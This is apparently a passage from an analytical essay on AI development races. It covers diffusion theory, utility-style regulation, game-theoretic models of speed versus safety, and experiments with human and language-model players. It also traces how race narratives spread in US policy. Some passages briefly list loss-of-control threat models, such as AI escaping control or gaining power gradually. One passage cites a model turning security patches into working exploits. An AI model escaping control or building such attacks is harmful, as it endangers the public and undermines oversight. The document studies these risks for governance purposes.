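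Ding attributes this to the number of people who could use the machines. Colleges that Congress had supported since 1862 trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, and engineers agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts. Germany had the better chemists, but the United States had a broader base of ordinary engineering skill. In 1913 the United States made about a third of the world's manufactured goods, more than Britain and Germany together.

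The case is good evidence that scientific leadership isn't enough, but weaker evidence that education and standards made the difference, because the United States also had a huge home market, cheap raw materials and expensive labour, all of which gave factory owners reason to buy machines. Ding's theory implies that a few months' lead in building models matters little compared with years of faster adoption, and that a country which is slow to adopt has time to notice and respond. Lagging can still do harm under this theory, since Britain lost its position to a country that adopted technology faster.

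Narayanan and Kapoor explain slow adoption by separating the invention of AI methods from the development of products, and both from the changes that people and organisations must make to use them. Each stage has its own speed limit. After Edison opened his first central power station, almost 40 years passed before electricity showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, retrained workers and gave them more autonomy.

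The need for safety testing slows adoption further. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already recognised the sepsis. Hospitals can find such errors only by trying a tool under real conditions, and they need these trials even when the underlying model improves.

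Some of their evidence on current use is now dated. They cite a study from August 2024 in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after the models' release. The revenue of frontier companies has since grown several-fold, which suggests much heavier use, though companies can pay for AI years before they reorganise their work around it.

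Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption also makes an arms race between countries less likely. They compare AI with nuclear power, since a country that adopts either carelessly suffers most of the accidents itself. Countries never raced to build reactors the way they raced to build nuclear weapons, and local safety fears held nuclear power back in many places. In the game's terms, a country that goes Fast bears most of d itself, so it has reason to slow down whatever its rival does. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument doesn't cover the area where a rival's lead is most likely to be decisive.

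### Few suppliers and many users

A technology can spread to every user while only a few companies supply it, because training a frontier model costs a great deal but serving one more customer costs little. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to build, each unit of service costs another $2, and customers want 10 billion units. With n equal suppliers, the average cost of a unit in dollars is

2 + n.

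A single supplier's cost is $3 a unit, while with five suppliers each one's cost is $7, because each must pay for its own model. If competition pushes the price down to $2, none of them recovers what it spent on its model. Some will leave the market, and the survivors can raise their prices. This is the classic argument for having a single supplier and regulating it as a utility, in this case at a price near $3.

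Such rules could also change the race between developers. A price cap would reduce the profit from having the best model, and so G. A common-access rule, which obliges a company to serve every customer on the same terms, would lower L if it covered competitors. In the earlier example of two labs, B's speed-up would no longer begin six months late, but only if the rule covered models that A preferred to keep for itself. The rule would also make distillation easier, and a national regulator could not impose it on a foreign rival.

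Common access can also conflict with safety. Google first offered Gemini 4 Carbon to a small number of cybersecurity defenders, because a model that finds software flaws is useful to attackers too. Even models some months behind the frontier pose this danger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. A regulator would need to let companies refuse some customers, but a company could abuse that exception to keep out competitors.

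Critics of utility regulation worry that it protects the companies it is meant to control. Licences and reporting duties cost a large company relatively little but can deter a new one, and the regulator depends on the incumbent for information. In 1955, for example, the US Federal Communications Commission sided with AT&T, which wanted to stop customers from using the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that clipped onto the telephone mouthpiece so that others in the room couldn't overhear. A court overturned the decision the following year. Narayanan and Kapoor have a related worry that restricting AI to a few trusted developers would concentrate the market and make society depend more on the safety of each one.

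The market of late 2026 fits the utility model only partly. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, counts only four substantial providers of closed models and a much more crowded field of open ones. Closed models keep their customers by making more valuable tasks possible, while prices fall for tasks that open models can already do. No company has held the lead securely enough to resemble a local power monopoly. A power station earns money for decades, which gives a regulator time to work out a fair price, whereas Gemini 4 Carbon lost first place within three weeks. The case for common access could become much stronger if one developer pulled far ahead. It could also be stronger for data centres, which competitors cannot replace as quickly as models.

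### If AI does the research

The evidence for diffusion comes mostly from a time when people did the research. A follower could expect to catch up by hiring similar people and reading the same papers. If the leader's AI does the research, the follower may not have access to that AI, and past rates of catching up may be a poor guide. The engineers Ding describes took decades to change an economy, but an AI company can change its own research within months, without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt the technology.

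Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that recursive self-improvement won't produce superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside its technical design. A drug still needs clinical trials, and an organisation still has to change how it works. This is a good reason to expect slow effects across the economy, but it is less persuasive for cyberattacks or AI research, where a developer can do much of the work on its own computers. They also wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, a claim that is harder to defend after METR's findings at Anthropic. They acknowledge in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

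A better reply is that followers can automate their research too. One can accept RAND's conditions for a lasting lead and still argue that imitation will remain strong enough to prevent one. Epoch AI's estimates give this some support. They put the open-weight lag at four months and eight index points since January 2026, only slightly more than the earlier estimate of three months and seven points. But a developer whose research was speeding up would have good reason to keep its newest model private, and a comparison of public models would then miss the gap as it began to grow.

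## What models say about prizes, safety and cooperation

In the two-developer game, each choice carried a fixed risk. Real developers can also decide how careful to be, and care takes time and staff that could go toward speed. In most formal models of this trade-off, a race becomes more dangerous as the consequences of losing get worse. The models' results differ on what happens when rivals are close together, when there are more of them, and when they can see each other's progress.

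### The cost of losing as a single number

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

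A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, neither knows how capable anyone is (itself included), and both choose the same s. Each then wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), which is es, so the team gains εes/µ. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/2. The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

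es/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e).

If this comes to more than 1, both teams choose complete safety. With n teams, the 2 becomes n.

When µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Each team expects a payoff of 1/4, but would expect 1/2 if both agreed on complete safety. If enmity falls to 0.8, the risk falls to 37.5 percent, and at 0.5 it disappears. A higher µ also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

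Knowing more makes the teams less careful. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take more risks to make up for it. If all capabilities are public, what matters is the leader's margin Δ over the second team. To draw level, the second team would have to accept a safety level of s − Δ, and it prefers to let the leader win if s(1 − e) is at least as large. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/e and no more. The formulas give these risks of disaster for µ = 1:

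| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams usually means more risk, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. The winner of a crowded race is then likely to be a strong team that had no need to skimp on safety. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five.

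The advice to keep rivals ignorant is less robust than the advice to reduce enmity. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that public information is usually safer than private information, except when a small lead nearly settles the race. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. A state that overestimates its rival may also overinvest in capability.

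Enmity (e) expresses the arms-race question in one number by combining the gain from leading with the loss from lagging. It is the difference in payoff between winning and losing, divided by the difference between winning and disaster. If a safe win is worth 10, a rival's safe win 2 and a disaster −10, then e is 8/20, or 0.4. Enmity depends on the technology as well as on hostility, because quick spread lowers e even between enemies and a winner-take-all technology raises it even between friends. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) similarly suggests that a firm may prefer a rival's success to a disaster if the first-mover advantage is weak.

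A worse disaster also lowers e. If the disaster in that example is worth −70 instead of −10, e falls to 0.1 and the teams take more care. But in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a worse disaster has no effect, because a player can't make it less likely by waiting.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how much of the danger comes from the prize. It models three companies, using a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which racing at full speed for 18 months carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. In every case the paper reports, removing the contest to be first closes most of the gap between racing and coordinated development. The inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk, but the result suggests that a rule on who receives the benefits of AI could achieve much of what a rule on speed would.

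### A laggard that can still win

Those teams choose their safety level once, before a single contest. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can wait until they understand a technology better. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3 and rises by chance over time. In every period, a state can wait or deploy any version up to its own level. A version at the state's own level is riskier than one a level below. At level 3, the technology is perfectly safe and effective. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e and a shared disaster is worth −1, so e represents enmity, as before.

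Suppose both states are at level 2. If both wait, each wins half the time and expects −e/2. One of them could instead keep deploying the weaker version, which it understands fairly well. Say that each attempt causes a disaster with probability δ, and ends the contest (through victory or disaster) with probability w. The contest then ends in disaster with probability δ/w. If knowledge rises slowly enough to ignore, deploying early is better when δ/w is less than e/2, or

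ew > 2δ.

In one of the paper's examples, δ is 0.01. If w is 0.125, any enmity above 0.16 makes a state deploy before the technology is safe.

When one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1, the laggard's only version is at the limit of its knowledge, and in the same example each attempt carries an 11 percent risk of disaster. If enmity is moderate, or if the laggard's version is unlikely to win, the laggard waits and the race is safer than when the two are tied. If enmity is high and the version has a fair chance of winning, the laggard takes the risk. The leader may then take more risk too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. The danger would then fall if the laggard caught up, since it could reach the same capability with a 1 percent risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar effect among human players.

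Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner near the end of a race. Runners who are level have little reason to risk cheating, and those far behind give up. A runner only somewhat behind may see a shortcut as the only way to win.

Better safety research can also backfire in this model. In an example with e = 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, neither does so before the technology is safe. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make disaster more likely overall, because the states would start to use a version they had been avoiding. Large improvements in safety still help, and higher enmity never makes the race safer.

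### When pausing is in a state's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys, while one that wins after pausing has none. Each state values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe at −C, where C is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence.

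The other two quantities are the capability gap and uncertainty, which together set each state's chance of winning. Uncertainty measures how much the outcome depends on luck. The paper describes it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but that doesn't match the model, in which one of the two states always wins.

Let p be the rival's chance of winning if both states follow the same policy. In the paper's case of "informed enemies", where W is 1 and luck matters little, pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses when

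C > 5.18p − 1,

and the best reply to a rival that races when

C > 19.73p − 1.

Equal rivals each have p = 0.5, so the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Between them is the assurance game. If one state has an 88 percent chance of winning, the thresholds differ between the leader and the laggard:

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Equal rivals | One state with an 88% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
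| 3 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If the prize, W, falls from 1 to 0.7, equal rivals can sustain a mutual pause when C is above 0.8, rather than only when it is above 1.6. Luck also makes pausing easier, because it can make a state that races less sure of winning.

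Armstrong and colleagues' model already allows for a catastrophe worse than defeat, though the paper presents this as a departure from their work. In their model, disaster is worse than losing whenever enmity (e) is below 1. On their scale, e equals W/(1 + C), and equal rivals can sustain a pause if e is below about 0.39. The paper's new outcomes come from making each state choose between a full pause and a race, and from the role of luck. These results depend heavily on the assumption that pausing removes all risk. If a pause only reduced the risk, the catastrophe would have to be worse to justify pausing.

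### Firms that can change speed

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that continuously adjust their speed and respond to each other. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster can happen whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold. The firms can race, or they can advance only as fast as the threshold rises.

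In the simplest case, the risk per unit of time is a constant λ whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If two equal firms race together instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they face the risk λ. Both therefore prefer pacing if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

That doesn't rule out a race, because a firm may expect its rival to race whatever it does. A firm that is ahead can still avoid the risk for a while by staying at the threshold until its rival catches up. This slows the growth of its profits by (1 − g)α, so permanent racing stops being stable only when

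λ > (1 − g)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two risk cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5 the firms race, and between 0.5 and 1 either racing or pacing can persist. Above 1, a firm has reason to slow down even if its rival won't. If safety advances faster, at g = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm gains less by advancing faster than safety does.

Greater rivalry can strengthen the case for a joint agreement, even though it should make AI more like an arms-race technology. A higher β means that a rival's progress hurts a firm more. This lowers the first cutoff and leaves the second unchanged, so firms can sustain pacing over a wider range of risks. When each firm's progress largely cancels out the other's, they lose little if both slow down. Greater rivalry does not weaken the temptation to race if there is no agreement.

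The leader's choice depends heavily on what it expects to happen after the follower catches up. In one example, a firm slightly ahead does well to slow down if both firms will then pace themselves. If the rival will race regardless, the leader does better to race at once, which earns it 0.3448 per unit of its initial profits, about 1.5 percent more than the 0.3396 it would earn by slowing down.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide new models for a time L, it can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. At some levels of risk, pacing survives only if L is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten L. Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose once and cannot react to a rival that breaks an agreement. AI developers can react, so Fudenberg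 and Koh's model is the better guide to transparency for companies trying to keep an agreement.

These firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster, so they may race at a level of risk the public would find unacceptable. Safety research also moves at a fixed speed in the model, so a firm cannot invest in it to make pacing easier.

### More firms in the race

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. In their model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift resources towards speed. This brings artificial general intelligence sooner and makes a catastrophe more likely when it arrives.

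When the number of firms exceeds a certain threshold, they race even though achieving the goal has a negative expected value. Suppose success is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, a catastrophe costs every firm 30, and its probability is 30 percent whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30, or −2, but losing is worth −9, so every firm would still rather win. A firm that stays out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, as Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

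The effect of giving each firm more resources reverses at the same point. With few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk because firms spend enough of them on safety, but in a crowded race they increase it. A general limit on computing power could therefore make a small group of developers less careful. In the model, if one firm can convincingly promise to go more slowly, its competitors slow down too. This may explain why some company leaders ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology, since a common rule would protect them from being overtaken.

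*Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, suggests the opposite about adding competitors. It finds that the danger comes from having at least two, and that adding more makes them less reckless. Whether a given level of activity is stable depends only on the most reckless player, and the others match that player. Together the papers give only weak support to merging five developers into two. Merging them into one would end the contest but create the concentration of power that critics of regulated monopolies worry about.

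### Close rivals or a clear leader

Whether a clear lead makes a race safer depends mainly on what the trailing developer can still do. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know each other's capabilities and enmity (e) is 1, a leader with a margin of 0.8 builds an AI that is 80 percent safe, while a leader with no margin takes no precautions. The runner-up can't win from far behind, so the leader can take more precautions without losing. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard can deploy an inferior version immediately and might win with it, so a moderate lead is more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high.

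In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, racing is hardest to avoid when states are level, but a lead can tempt the laggard to overtake a leader that has paused. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lead can start cooperation between firms, because the leader slows down and lets the follower catch up. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a more explicit bargain, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. They find that if the rewards for being first are high, the bargain works only when the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small.

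The leading AI companies of late 2026 were close together, and those behind could release products at any time, so it isn't safe to assume that a slightly larger lead would calm the race. Helping a laggard catch up isn't clearly safer, because one that was too far behind to compete might become capable enough to gamble. Stafford and colleagues are wary of using their results to manipulate the gap between great powers, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

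### Gains measured against a rival's

In these models, a developer dislikes a rival's success only because it lowers the developer's own payoff. Political scientists have argued over whether states also object to the gap itself. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco argued that states may refuse a deal that benefits them if it benefits their partner more. Under anarchy, today's partner may use its larger gains against them later. Grieco wrote a state's payoff as

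own gain − k × (partner's gain − own gain),

where k is larger between old adversaries and when security is at stake. Suppose a deal gives one state 3 and its partner 5. At k = 1 the first state values the deal at 1 and accepts. At k = 2 it values the deal at −1 and refuses, although it would be richer with the deal than without it. Apart from a change of scale, this is the formula with the rivalry coefficient ψ from *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, with ψ equal to k/(1 + k).

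Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that this fear weakens quickly when there are more than two states. A state that loses ground to its partner still gains on everyone outside the deal. If three other states get nothing and the first state compares itself with the average of the other four, that average is 1.25, so the state that gets 3 is now ahead and accepts even at k = 2. The extra states make less difference if the partner is the only country that poses a threat. More players may also make agreements more attractive while making the race more dangerous, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

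In the model from Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), states care only about their own gains, but a state that pulls ahead may be able to attack. If war would gain that state more than it would lose by fighting, a partner's larger gain can later become a loss for the other state, and cooperation breaks down. The same states can accept the same unequal deal if they would lose too much by fighting.

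Powell explains where k comes from, and this argument is the most useful of the three for AI. A country has good reason to fear a rival's larger gains if the rival could use them to coerce it before the lead fades. Nuclear deterrence makes such coercion harder, so even a large economic lead need not prevent an agreement. Companies can't invade each other, but they have a similar reason to worry about a rival's lead, because a richer company can outspend a competitor until it fails.

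### Winning a harmful prize

All of this assumes that winning is worth something. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that AI is not clearly an arms race, because going fast may be a mistake even for a selfish developer. Many groups are trying to build AI quickly, but that doesn't show that doing so is in their interest. Grace compares them to cities that each hurry to pull a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies do. The horse might contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and the other cities' haste is not evidence of either.

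In an earlier essay for Time, *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) compares the AI race to a group of people on thin ice. All of them could get what they want by walking carefully, but one might sprint out of fear that another will, believing they would sprint more carefully than the other person. Grace points out that one side can at least win an ordinary arms race, while the winner of this one might be the AI itself.

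Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs can be used to test the argument. Suppose a rival is certain to finish first unless you do. Winning is worth s, the probability that your AI is safe, and losing is worth the probability that the rival's AI is safe times 1 − e. If the rival's AI is 60 percent safe and e is 0.5, losing is worth 0.3. You would then rather win with an AI that has a 65 percent chance of causing a disaster, because that is worth 0.35. A dangerous prize therefore doesn't by itself make holding back the best choice, because losing may expose you to much the same danger.

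The Trojan horse analogy makes restraint look easier than this. A city can leave its horse outside and watch its enemies suffer if the soldiers attack only the city that lets them in. But if the soldiers would go on to attack every city, one city's recklessness endangers them all. The analogy therefore fits accidents that mainly hurt the developer's own country better than a loss of control that threatens everyone.

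The thin ice analogy fits shared danger better, and also shows how a race can start without enmity. With no enmity (e = 0), a developer wants to win only if its AI would be safer than its rival's. If two developers each believe they are the more careful one, both will race.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) strengthen Grace's case in *The Manhattan Trap*. They start from the racers' own belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that if this is true, racing to build it risks war and loss of control. They add that a race could undermine liberal democracy.

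*Against racing to AGI* builds the argument in steps. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma and lowers the payoffs from racing twice:

| Outcome for one side | Case for racing | After counting the risks | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first reduction reflects five dangers: an AI that escapes control, misuse by whoever controls the AI, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Making an AI follow its owner's intentions would address only the first danger. A race also makes safety research less useful, because discovering that a model is dangerous helps only if the developer is in a position to stop. The second reduction reflects doubts that the leader would gain a decisive advantage,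 since rivals could steal its model or sabotage its project.

In the last column, racing is still never worse than holding back, although the paper concludes that it is no longer the dominant strategy. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A state that sees any chance of its rival racing would therefore still race. The paper's conclusion would hold only if racing alone were worth less than 3, which would create an assurance game, or if a race by both sides were worse than letting the rival win. The paper raises the second possibility in a footnote, noting that human extinction may be much worse than domination by an adversary.

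Its better argument is that one side's choice affects the other's. With the payoffs in the last column, holding back is better if it reduces the chance that the rival races by more than a third, for example from 90 percent to below 60 percent. The exact fraction means little because only the order of the payoffs counts, but holding back clearly has to affect the rival's choice substantially. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result on commitments suggests that it could, if the rival believes the commitment. The paper takes no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, and argues that such certainty is unrealistic. A state that races on that assumption may convince a hesitant rival that both have to race.

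## How belief in a winner-take-all race spreads and changes behaviour

In a formal model, a hesitant developer races once it expects its rival to race. There was little direct evidence on whether people behave this way until two studies from the summer of 2026 and a long series of role-playing games provided some. Players in these games knew from the rules what they could win by coming first, but real developers and governments have to form their own beliefs about the prize, and much of what they hear comes from people with a stake in what they conclude.

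### A race for two pounds

In July 2026 Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In their online experiment, pairs of strangers played rival technology companies. In each round both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company one step forward, and Unsafe moved it one and a half steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

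Choosing Unsafe also earned more in every round. Against a Safe rival it earned 2.4 units, compared with 1 for Safe, and against an Unsafe rival it earned 2, compared with 0.6. At the end, the winner, but not the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

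In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 each if the maximum risk is 10 percent, but only about 27 if it is 60 percent and 7 if it is 90 percent. The temptation to choose Unsafe is still large, because the smallest lead wins the whole prize and a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe. Even in the riskiest version, that one choice carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback and raises the player's expected payoff from 59 to about 99.

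Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions that 338 of them made from the second round onward. The data did not support the main predictions they had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, although the researchers had expected more caution at 90 percent. Also contrary to their predictions, people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles before the race, did not predict how they played. In the 10 percent version, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. Risk therefore seems to have made some difference, though this result is only just statistically significant.

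The rival's last move was a better predictor. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe. At that ratio, a player who chose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe move would choose it about 70 percent of the time after an Unsafe one. For players who had just chosen Safe themselves, the odds were 1.9 times as high in the main analysis, but only 1.3 times as high, narrowly missing statistical significance, in an analysis that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. Part of the link may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than players reacting to their rivals.

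The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) in one of the two fullest analyses, and smaller and not significant in the other. A player needs two rounds of Unsafe against a Safe rival to gain one step, so most gaps would have had a modest effect. Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival showed the opposite tendency, if anything. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for all these patterns after their predictions had failed, and describe the results as exploratory.

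Someone who will gamble with £2 may be much more careful with a company or a country. The setback also hurt only the winner, so the experiment resembles a developer ruining itself more than an accident that harms everyone. Because every player had a rival and the same prize, the experiment can't show how much of the recklessness came from competition, or whether players would have been more careful if they had believed second place was nearly as good as first.

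### Language models in the same race

In August, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven language models in the same game, with each model playing against itself. They compared the first five rounds with those of the human players:

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
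| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, but it did not play like people. Pham and colleagues identified eleven common patterns of play across all the races. People used all eleven, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none of them. The choices of people and Claude Sonnet 5 depended mostly on what the rival had just done, but GPT-5-nano's depended more on how far ahead or behind it was.

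In some runs, the prompt told a model how willing its company's executive was to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' appetite for risk, measured with gambles, had almost no relation to how they played. The comparison is unfair, though, because a description in a prompt works much like an instruction, while the gambles measured a preference people already had.

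It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on another model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but could work out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. Its share of Unsafe choices also ranged from zero to about a third depending on the story used to present the same payoffs. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for people in research on races, at least until researchers check that each model can follow the game.

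### Forty-three strategy games

Role-playing games let players do things these experiments leave out, such as negotiate, spy and break promises. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually play the governments of the United States and China and a technology company from each country. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides up its research effort, and can keep either secret. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

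When all research was public, the companies "almost always" began to race, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't give a count. In most games the governments also competed through the companies, for example by funding them or buying their services, and in a large minority the governments competed directly. Company teams spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns, but no team ever accepted.

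In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The players feared that a rival that finished first could take away their country's independence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a good outcome often requires an agreement that both countries will keep their own form of government, whoever finishes first. In terms of the two-developer game, such a guarantee reduces the cost of lagging (L) if the country that is behind believes it.

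Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each team in private whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. Cooperation usually required a government to take control of its company or form a partnership with it. The best results came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years of game time and agreed on strict verification. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) reports a similar pattern in earlier versions of the game, where agreements were easier if they started early, if the players saw a common threat or if they were inclined to cooperate anyway.

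The companies raced partly because Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would run ahead unless governments acted early. Three of them also ran the games, judged the results of players' actions and wrote the paper. They wrote it largely from memory, since they had filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were American or European, including those who played Chinese leaders.

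Nobody delayed, and ignorance does not explain why, because at least 39 games included people with expert knowledge of AI. The way the games end might explain it. A team that waits in the last turn gives up its chance to win, and its mistakes destroy only an imaginary world, while real leaders have to live with the consequences of theirs. The games are therefore more useful for finding ways an agreement could fail than for estimating how often one would.

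### From a Chinese plan to "Winning the Race"

The idea that AI is a race between countries became common in 2017. China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. The same year, Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world" (CNAS, *Killer Apps*, 2019).

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race, including pressure to cut corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. They accepted that the narrative had some basis, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and governments had announced large ambitions. But they thought the research community could describe AI in ways that encouraged cooperation.

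Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the idea of an AI race spread from technology companies and policy circles to the US government. According to the New Yorker, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

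At first, many officials worried about anyone misusing advanced AI. During 2021 and 2022 this became a concern about China in particular, according to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. After the release of ChatGPT a month later, many in Washington also came to believe that artificial general intelligence was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. These beliefs turned an ordinary rivalry into a winner-take-all race. In November 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire the technology, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes.

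Companies used the race to argue against regulation. Industry witnesses at Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 often invoked competition between countries, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI policy in 2025, the large AI companies adopted the language of national security, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents. OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times, partly to argue for building data centres and relaxing copyright rules on training data.

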